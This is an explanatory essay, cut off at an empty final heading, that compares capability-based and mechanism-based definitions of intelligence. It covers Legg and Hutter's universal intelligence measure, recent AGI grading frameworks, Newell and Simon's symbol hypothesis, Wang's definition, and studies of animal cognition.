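# Defining intelligence by what a system can do or by how it works

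## Two questions people ask with the word intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Pei Wang notes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a 2018 survey found hundreds of proposals. Much of the disagreement is about whether the word describes what a system achieves or how it achieves it. On a capability-based definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can achieve goals or perform tasks, however it does so. On a mechanism-based definition, a system is intelligent only if its results come from a certain kind of internal process, such as reasoning, planning or understanding. A mixed definition requires both a level of success and a kind of process. When only people could play chess or translate a letter, the choice of definition hardly mattered, because they all did so in a human way. Computers now do these things too, often by other means, so a system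 can be intelligent under one definition but not another.

Chess is the standard example. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and programs that run on a laptop now beat every human player. Suppose Ana and Ben both know one of these programs well. They agree about its results and that it can do nothing except play chess. They also agree that it works by search, an explicit procedure that examines many possible sequences of moves before choosing one, and that it gets through millions of positions in the time a person needs for a few. Ana calls it intelligent because it finds moves that no grandmaster would find, while Ben calls it a very fast calculator. Showing them more of the program would not settle their dispute, because they already agree about the program.

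Like Ben, one participant in the online discussion *Why do you have a distinction between true intelligence* concedes that chess programs "do look like intelligence" but declines to call them intelligent. Wang observes that people seldom consider it intelligent to work through every possibility, even when doing so solves the problem perfectly. (Real chess programs skip most of the possibilities, but people react to them the same way.) Ana can cite Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, who used the word "intelligence" to mean "the ability to solve hard problems". She is answering the question "What can it do?", while Ben is answering "How does it do it?"

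Some people who ask what a system can do still disagree with Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry holds that if someone had switched Deep Blue to a variant of chess that nobody had played before, children with no chess expertise would have easily beaten it. This objection is about how little the machine could do, so a person could accept it and refuse to call Deep Blue intelligent without ever asking how it chose its moves.

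### The basic terms

Behaviour is whatever an outside observer could record a system doing, such as the moves a chess program plays or the sentences a chatbot prints. A goal is the result that makes the behaviour count as a success. In chess, the rules make checkmate the goal, but the program does not have to contain anything that represents checkmate as something to aim at. Whether it does depends on its mechanism, the parts and steps inside it that produce its behaviour.

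Performance is what a system did on the tasks testers gave it. Capability is what it would succeed at over a stated range of tasks and conditions, including ones nobody has tried it on. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for properties such as fragility. To call a wine glass fragile is to say, roughly, that it would shatter if something struck it, and McKitrick (1999) points out in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* that a glass can stay fragile without ever shattering. Such properties are usually called dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) entry lists "capability" among the other words for them. Skills are like this too. Barack and Jaegle (2022) observe in *Extended Intelligence* that being good at maths implies that a student could solve some problems she has never seen, as well as the ones she has already done.

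McKitrick distinguishes the fragility of a glass from its causal basis, the features of the glass that make it shatter. A house of cards is also fragile, but its internal structure has little in common with that of a glass. Capability and mechanism are related in much the same way, since two systems may both be able to win at chess but work quite differently inside.

The comparison with glass has a complication, because a glass packed in foam would not break when struck. Some philosophers say that the packed glass is still fragile and the foam masks its fragility. Others say that it is now disposed to break only when unpacked. In practice, stating the conditions avoids the problem. For example, the claim "This program can beat a grandmaster" is incomplete until someone adds how much time and what hardware the program gets.

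Conditions matter a great deal for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numerical settings that a computer adjusts automatically. It is trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A tester who used only lists of thirty letters would have recorded an almost perfect performance and wrongly credited GPT-4 with the capability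 to count.

Bad scores can mislead as well. A false-belief test checks whether a child understands that other people can believe untrue things, but a child who understands this may still fail because the wording of the question confuses her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a language model that cannot reply in the format a test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant ability.

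Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude that a benchmark score is never a direct measurement of capability. People infer capability from the score, using a theory, usually unstated, of what it means to be capable at the task. One such theory, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from Harding and Sharadin, is that a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "tried" is awkward for a program, but requiring reliable success excludes flukes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a way to quantify this idea. Researchers grade each task by how much it demands, measure how the system's success rate falls as the demands rise, and use the resulting curve to predict its performance on tasks outside the test.

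### Three maps of the field

The best-known scheme for sorting definitions of AI comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It classifies them by the kind of system researchers are meant to build. The system may have to think in a certain way or only act in a certain way, and the standard may be human performance or ideal rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing given what one knows.

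| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Systems that think like humans | Systems that think rationally |
| Acting | Systems that act like humans | Systems that act rationally |

Mechanism-based definitions belong in the top row. For example, the philosopher John Haugeland described the aim of AI as "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". Capability-based definitions belong at the bottom right, where the system has to do well, by any method. The bottom-left box doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its main example is Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The judge sees only behaviour, but the computer passes by resembling a person rather than by doing tasks well, so a machine that could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would have to hide that ability in order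 to pass.

David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, wanted instead to say what it takes to understand an information-processing system such as the brain, and in 1982 he proposed three levels of description. (His 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four.) Ku and colleagues repeat his example of a cash register. The computational level describes what problem the register solves and what the ideal solution would be. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and addition has that property. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as gears in an old register or circuits in a new one.

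A capability-based definition needs only Marr's computational level and a measure of how well the system solves the problem described there. Most mechanism-based definitions concern the algorithmic level, because reasoning and planning are kinds of procedure. The view that only living brain tissue can be intelligent concerns the implementation level. Marr's scheme gives no reason to prefer any of these positions. Marr thought that a full understanding requires all three levels, but someone can agree with him and still want the word "intelligent" to depend on just one.

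Wang's own scheme makes finer distinctions. Wang describes both a person and a computer as streams of inputs, internal states and outputs, then sorts definitions of AI by what in the computer must resemble the person.

| Wang's type | What has to resemble the human case | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs, as in a simulated brain | Mechanism-based |
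| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, as in the Turing test | Neither: outward, but about likeness |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems | Capability-based |
| Function | The step from problem to solution in one mental function, such as learning or planning | Either |
| Principle | The rule that leads from a whole history of experience to a whole history of action | Either |

The function row has "either" because "planning" can name a job or a way of working. A system qualifies under the first meaning if it produces good plans, and under the second only if it works in that way. Wang's principles category includes theories of rationality that differ considerably, among them Marcus Hutter's and his own. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Hutter and Shane Legg, defines intelligence by capability, as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Wang's definition,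 "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", partly concerns how the system must work.

Wang doubts that these approaches will converge, because progress towards a faithful model of the brain need not be progress towards a machine that solves hard problems, or vice versa. Wang also sees a difficulty with the capability type, since someone has to decide which problems count. If all of them do, AI is just another name for computing. If the list includes only problems that the human mind alone can solve, then, as in the old joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", every success removes a problem from it.

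### Understanding against acting successfully

The argument between Ana and Ben continues in print. In "Two Concepts of Intelligence", a post for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer contrasted intelligence as understanding with intelligence as acting successfully. Meyer's follow-up, *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (2026), favors the second. It criticizes, among others, the physicist Roger Penrose, who prefers the term "artificial cleverness" because he thinks AI mimics the output of intelligence without the underlying insight.

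Meyer replies that the tools show every outward sign of intelligence. They translate a sentence meaning "he sees her" into correct English and can then explain the grammar better than many native speakers would. Those speakers use "him" and "her" faultlessly without knowing what an accusative is, and nobody thinks they are stupid for it. Meyer therefore argues that the people who say the machines do not understand bear the burden of proof, and that they should devise an experiment at which humans succeed and the tools fail.

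This is a fair challenge if intelligence is a capability, but Penrose has little reason to take it up. If intelligence depends on insight, a machine might match people in every experiment and still lack insight, just as Ben's calculator would still be a calculator however many more times it won. Meyer could ask Penrose how anyone would detect that insight was missing, and why it matters when the results are the same. Those are good questions, but they are about which definition to adopt, and no one can answer them with a higher test score.

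### What a definition can be for

The first reader to comment on Meyer's essay was exasperated that people had written so much about something nobody had defined precisely. A definition helps only if one knows what it is for. Hitchcock, in *Definition*, distinguishes three things a person may do in defining a term: report how people already use it, stipulate how to understand it in some context, or advocate a position on an issue.

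A report of how people use a word can be false, because it can be checked against their usage. An accurate report on "intelligence" has to include two senses, one about how a system works and one about what it can do. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes the ability "to carry on abstract thinking", which is a process, and the ability to adapt to new situations in life, which is a result. It also includes a definition that mixes the two, on which an intelligent person acts purposefully, thinks rationally and deals effectively with the environment.

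A stipulation is neither true nor false, though Hitchcock adds that it can be wise or unwise. Researchers at the World Bank once set the line for "extreme poverty" at $1.25 a day and later moved it to $1.90, measured in newer prices. Nobody could count the extremely poor until someone had drawn a line. A line at $500 a day would have been useless for deciding whom to help, but it would not have been an error of fact. Once the line is set, how many people fall below it is a question of fact, and so is whether a given chess program meets a given definition of intelligence.

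Most definitions of intelligence in AI research are what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that an explication keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest to suit a purpose. Wang borrows Carnap's four requirements for a good explication: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity rules out extreme definitions, such as one on which the average person is not intelligent, or one on which only a person ever could be. Beyond that, the requirements conflict with each other, and researchers weigh them differently depending on their goals.

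An employer who wants to know which jobs a system could take over needs a test of results, which a capability-based definition supplies. A psychologist who wants to use a program as a theory of human thought also needs it to reach its answers the way people do, and would reject a program that gave all the right answers by a different process. Matching answers don't show that the processes match, because an algorithm can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a natural process even if nature does not compute one from the other, as Rapaport (2020) points out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*

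## Defining intelligence by what a system can do

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and chess programs. In *Universal Intelligence* they gathered experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, picked out what these had in common, and arrived at the definition quoted earlier, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula, which required them to make choices that looser capability-based definitions leave open.

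### Legg and Hutter's measure

The system under test, which Legg and Hutter call the agent, interacts with an environment in turns. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. Always guessing one head works well if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of the results will do better if they are heavily biased. The agent's goal is to collect reward, but it has to find out what earns reward because nobody tells it, just as nobody can explain a maze to a rat.

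The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π (pi) is the agent, defined mathematically as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. How the agent carries out the rule does not matter, so a person pushing buttons would count. Each μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

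The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the definition also requires choosing a standard computer, called the reference machine.

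Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think that preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter also want to reward good judgement rather than luck. Suppose a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands each one over if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying "yes" every time. If the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth, a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive when the sensible player doesn't. The sensible player still does better on average across many environments when the simple ones are weighted most heavily.

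Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, and that testing for it is a separate task. They can still rank simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low, and so does Deep Blue, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A basic program scores higher than Deep Blue if it records which actions have led to reward after which observations and mostly repeats the best ones. The definition gives little support to Ana, who called a chess program intelligent because of the moves it finds.

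Planning raises an agent's score only when it brings in more reward. In another of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest, which earns a little each turn, or climb, which earns nothing. Sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that looks one turn ahead keeps resting, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by considering every possible future and picking the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a program that just stored AIXI's first moves could score almost as well.

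### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two systems to compare. The planner compares predicted futures before it acts, and the reflex system responds to each observation in a fixed way.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Planner's reward | Reflex system's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

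The planner's score is 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32, or about 0.291. The reflex system's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.7 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.319. The planner does better in two of the three environments, but the reflex system ranks higher because A has more weight than B and C together.

Swapping the complexities, so that A has 5 and C has 2, raises the planner's score to about 0.356 and lowers the reflex system's to about 0.166. The planner now counts as the more intelligent system, although neither system has changed and each would still earn what it did before.

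Changing the reference machine can have this effect. Mathematicians usually treat Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the machine, because switching machines changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few bits hardly matter for a string a million bits long. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. A shift of three bits each for A and C was enough to reverse the ranking above.

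Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitable reference machine, any agent that a computer could run can score as close to the maximum as one likes, even an agent that does nothing. Suppose an environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after it first acts. If this environment has a very short program on the reference machine, it outweighs almost everything else, and the agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. By a similar argument, an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point by showing that, for any single environment, some reference machine makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its result there.

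The obvious defence is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly capable agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test whose environments are randomly chosen programs run on a simple machine. The results were sensible and stayed much the same when the researchers made small changes to the machine. But this was the first and only basic design they tried, and they acknowledge that it is only one data point. There is also no agreed way to decide which machines are natural. One could require a machine that needs only a short program to imitate some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone must then choose the standard.

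Even with a sensible machine, simple environments dominate. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A system could make enormous progress in very complex environments and hardly move up the scale. (Complex environments are not always difficult. One that pays the maximum whatever the agent does is easy, however intricate it is.)

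### Definitions for practical use

Companies and governments need a definition they can apply to actual systems. Most recent proposals define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people can. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them, the first of which is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". On this view, an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand as people do. The paper accepts that whether a machine can think is an interesting question, but argues that what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. A footnote adds that research into the inner workings of AI may eventually make it possible to measure processes too.

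Their scheme grades systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
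| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. To be rated general, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues do not list these tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that some critics also find the choice between "narrow" and "general" too crude. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead offers a graded scale, with a level for agents that succeed in areas requiring different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.

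*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to correlate in people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

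This definition scores a system on tasks, as a capability-based definition would, but Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a language model that cannot form lasting memories can still work on a large program if someone feeds the whole program into it each time. They object partly that this takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that last for days or weeks. That objection is about capability, and longer tasks would test it. But they also want to know whether a system has the particular abilities that people have. If a model with a good filing system did every job as well as a person with a good memory, a purely capability-based definition would give no reason to score the model lower.

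A more recent framework from Google DeepMind avoids this problem by explicitly disregarding the method a system uses. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also list ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, but they define each by what a system can accomplish. Their list also includes planning, under "executive functions", but as a task to accomplish rather than a method. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report the share of people the system outperformed in each faculty, presenting the ten results as a profile rather than adding them together.

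### Why look only at inputs and outputs?

Engineers can test a device by watching the steps inside it (white-box testing) or by looking only at what goes in and what comes out (black-box testing). In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue that a useful definition of intelligence must allow black-box testing. Theories of how intelligence works come mostly from the study of people and animals, and they may help as little with machines as a zoologist's account of swimming helps with submarines. Black-box testing also keeps testers from being biased by how a system works, so they cannot fail a machine because "that's not how humans think". On this view, white-box testing is still useful for finding out where a system went wrong when it fails.

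Ben might reply that he doesn't care about bias, because he wants to know whether the machine understands anything. Legg and Hutter answer that if understanding affects how well a system does in some environment, their measure already includes it, because the measure covers every environment. If understanding has no effect on performance, they see no practical reason to care about it, even if the machine works entirely from a gigantic look-up table. The first half of this argument is stronger for the formula than for any real test, which can only sample a few environments and might miss the ones where understanding matters. The second half will persuade only people who already wanted to know about results.

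Sritriratanarak and Garcia define intelligence as a combination of skill, learning, knowledge and reasoning, so success at one task is not enough. They call a system skilled if it usually picks one of the best available outputs, as chess programs do in chess and language models do in conversation. Learning fits well with a definition based on inputs and outputs, since a tester can give a system new information and see whether its answers improve. Reasoning fits less well because they define it as using an internal model of the world to predict what an action will lead to. A black-box tester can see the predictions but not the model, and so can conclude only that the system behaves as if it had one. If the system must actually have such a model, the definition no longer depends only on inputs and outputs.

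### Choosing the goals and the weights

Wang points out that someone has to decide which problems count, and the same is true of goals. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that this may leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which often have no clear price. They prefer tasks that people value in any way, though people value different things.

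The weights given to the abilities matter as much as the choice of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for taking an average, because a high mark for one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent, however fast it is. If storing long-term memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%. Multiplying the ten marks instead of adding them would give it zero, because its mark for storing long-term memories is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the separate marks alongside it.

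Having to choose weights doesn't by itself make a capability-based definition arbitrary. Once the weights are fixed, a system's score is a matter of fact, just as the number of people below the World Bank's poverty line is once the line is set. It would be unfair to choose the weights after seeing the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues on this point because psychologists had already settled on the ten abilities, so no one can quietly drop the ones a favoured system fails. Adapting the tests to machines and weighting them still involved choices, which the people who made them should disclose.

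If one system does at least as well as another on every task, and better on at least one, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, unless the tasks it wins have zero weight. This method works for a limited list of tasks but not for the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, where Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ever beats another in this way. For any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does and gives its rival less reward. To say that a person is more intelligent than an agent that does nothing, one must therefore either leave out some environments or weight them.

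The purpose of a system often determines how much weight to give each environment. Suppose a warehouse owner expects environment A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. With the rewards from the worked example, the planner would average 0.75 and the reflex system 0.675, so she should buy the planner. She can work this out without a reference machine. But she has learned only which system is better for her warehouse, and an owner with a different mix of work could be right to buy the reflex system.

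### One scale or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that AI researchers hold, often without saying so. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity, which every intelligent system has to some degree, and that a dolphin, a person and a program can therefore be ranked on one scale. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature in a particular setting, with no common standard for ranking them. Most researchers fall somewhere in between.

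Legg and Hutter's formula is a realist one, since it adds results from every environment into a single number. Both men also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI as moving along a "continuum of machine intelligence" from human level to systems more capable than large organizations of people.

Desert ants are a good case for the pluralists. An ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, and uses this to head straight home across ground with no landmarks. This method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that remembered landmarks would do much better. Each method works very well in its own environment, so neither animal is clearly the better navigator. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, how to find a good path without complete information, and differ only in how they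 solve it. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in a scientist's description, and that the ant is not trying to solve a general problem of navigation.

A problem with pluralism is that if we judge each creature only by the standards of its own surroundings, every species that has survived is intelligent in its own way, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that under pluralism other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, might become more useful to study.

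A capability-based definition does not require either view in full. "More intelligent than" can mean "better over this range of tasks, with these weights", which is a clear comparison and does not assume that one true scale exists. Someone who cannot justify the weights can stop at a profile, as Burnell and colleagues do. In the worked example, the profile would say that the reflex system is better in A and the planner is better in B and C. A realist will feel that this leaves the real question unanswered, but showing that there is such a question requires a reason, independent of anyone's purposes, to prefer one set of weights. The search for a natural reference machine has so far failed to provide one.

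### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more accurately than any human. If intelligence is success at tasks, the calculator seems to qualify as highly intelligent.

Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", and Stockfish at Level 5. Both outperform every human at one narrow task, so performance cannot explain why they are at opposite ends of the table. Morris and colleagues presumably followed the ordinary idea of what counts as AI, which may depend partly on how the programs work. Their first principle was supposed to exclude that consideration.

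The better answer for someone who wants a capability-based definition is that the calculator can do too little. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it earns reward only where arithmetic helps, so its score is tiny. It also fails the test of learning that Sritriratanarak and Garcia propose, since working through a thousand problems does not make it better at the next one. But if calculators are too narrow to be intelligent, so is Deep Blue, which can only play chess, however hard chess is for people. Ana would have to say that Deep Blue is extraordinarily good at chess but not very intelligent, or explain why chess should count for so much more than multiplication.

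Someone could also combine many narrow programs in one machine. Legg and Hutter warn that a machine with separate routines for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. This is a problem for tests with a known list of questions, so Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their tasks private. A machine built only to pass the old tasks would do badly on new ones. If a machine kept succeeding at whatever tasks the testers invented, a capability-based definition would have to count it as intelligent, however it worked inside.

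AI systems now often come with tools such as calculators, search engines and programs that run code. Burnell and colleagues would test the system and its tools together, because the parts are often secret or hard to separate and because people use them together anyway. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when you hand her a calculator. She can do more with it than without it, so a tester has to say whether the score measures her alone or her and the calculator together.

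## Defining intelligence by how a system works

Ben refuses to call a chess program intelligent because of how it finds its moves. He therefore needs to tell Ana how a program would have to find them for him to call it intelligent. People who share his reaction have given very different answers, and a system can count as intelligent under one answer but not under another.

### Manipulating symbols

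Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, argued in 1976 that intelligence comes from manipulating symbols. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can stand for something and can combine with other symbols into longer expressions. A program that stacks toy blocks might store the expression ON(A, B), meaning that block A is on block B, together with a rule that it may pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. To move B, the program finds ON(A, B) and writes a new expression that makes moving A its first goal. Newell and Simon called a machine that creates, copies, changes and deletes expressions a physical symbol system. They hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. This meant that every generally intelligent system would prove to be a physical symbol system, and that any sufficiently large physical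 symbol system could be programmed to become generally intelligent.

Newell and Simon, however, defined intelligence by what a system can do. In a passage that Wang quotes, they describe general intelligent action as behaviour that suits the system's own ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within limits of speed and complexity. Their hypothesis about symbols is a claim about which mechanisms can meet that definition, and evidence could refute it. If a system without symbols coped with as many situations as people do, the hypothesis would be wrong. Someone who had turned the hypothesis into a definition could reply that the system was not intelligent, whatever it did.

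It is hard to say whether large language models support the hypothesis, though they ought to be a good test of it. They run on computers, which are symbol systems by Newell and Simon's standard. But the symbols the computer handles stand for the network's numerical settings, and no programmer wrote anything like ON(A, B). The network may or may not have learned something that works as a symbol for a block. To find out, researchers would have to agree on what a symbol would look like inside the network and then look for one.

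### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang wants a definition that covers people, animals and possible aliens but leaves out ordinary software. It should not require a system to resemble a human brain. Wang points out that flying and flying like a bird are different engineering goals, and that an engineer who confuses them will reject good designs because they are unlike birds.

In Wang's view, all intelligent systems adapt while short of knowledge and resources. This means that the system is finite, so it has to manage limited speed and memory. It also works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. Finally, it is open, meaning nobody restricts in advance what it may have to deal with. A doctor in an emergency room works under all three conditions. She cannot consider every possible diagnosis, the next patient may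 interrupt her, and that patient may have a disease she has never seen.

Adaptation here means trying to meet such demands by drawing on past experience, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the doctor treats a rash the way her last hundred cases taught her, she is adapting, even if this patient has something new and gets worse. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* says testers should check whether a system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience, rather than whether it actually does. On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a conventional program. A program that sorts a million names without error has no intelligence. Wang accepts that a fixed ability is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment.

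AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, does not meet Wang's requirements, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang's own program, NARS, has to divide its time among many tasks according to their priority, and it forgets things to save space. It may handle the same question differently the second time because its beliefs have changed.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks "could play a slightly larger role", as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. That seems right, since one might hesitate to call a system intelligent if it kept adjusting sensibly to its experience but kept failing because its surroundings changed each time. Wang's definition would still count that system as intelligent.

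### Foresight and imagination in animals

Psychologists who study animals often have a more specific mechanism in mind. A raven finds a piece of food hanging from a branch on a long string. She looks at it for a minute, pulls up a length of string with her beak, steps on it to hold it in place, and pulls up the next length, until she can reach the food. A common explanation is that she knew something about how strings behave, imagined a solution and planned the steps. The philosopher of science Marta Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, calls this way of thinking the Standard View. It divides animals into those that use imagination, foresight and causal reasoning, which are intelligent, and those that rely on inborn programs or associative learning, which are not. (Associative learning is learning to connect things that occur together, as when a rat connects pressing a lever with getting food.)

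The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a creature that acts on inborn programs Darwinian, and one that learns by trial and error Skinnerian. A Popperian creature first tries out actions in an inner model of the world, so that it can discard bad ones before they harm it.

The usual example of an unintelligent animal is the digger wasp. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. The nineteenth-century naturalist Jean Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again, and according to a popular retelling she did this forty times in a row. The check, which had looked like sensible caution, seemed to be part of a fixed sequence that a small change could disrupt.

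The Standard View defines intelligence by both a capability and a mechanism. The researchers Halina discusses mostly describe intelligent behaviour as achieving goals flexibly in a wide range of situations, but some of them don't call behaviour intelligent if the wrong kind of mechanism produces that flexibility. According to one review she quotes, scientists usually define animal intelligence "by exclusion", as complex, flexible behaviour that conditioning and fixed action patterns cannot easily explain. The reliability of such a definition depends on how well scientists currently understand what conditioning and fixed action patterns can do.

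Halina argues that supposedly simple mechanisms, such as imprinting and associative learning, can do far more than the Standard View allows. In one experiment, researchers showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of objects that were either the same or different. The ducklings later preferred pairs of unfamiliar objects that had the same relation. They had learned an abstract relation through imprinting, a textbook case of a simple inborn mechanism. Bird nests, which most people attribute to instinct, involve several kinds of learning, and the story of the wasp appears to be a myth. Halina also argues that associative learning can be flexible.

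The Standard View excluded instinct and association mainly because they seemed inflexible. If they are not especially inflexible, its defenders need another reason to say that the ducklings are flexible but not intelligent. Halina gives up on a precise definition. She treats "intelligence" as an umbrella term that researchers can use to pick out a broad class of phenomena, which they should then study under more specific headings such as learning and problem solving.

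### Human-like and human-level

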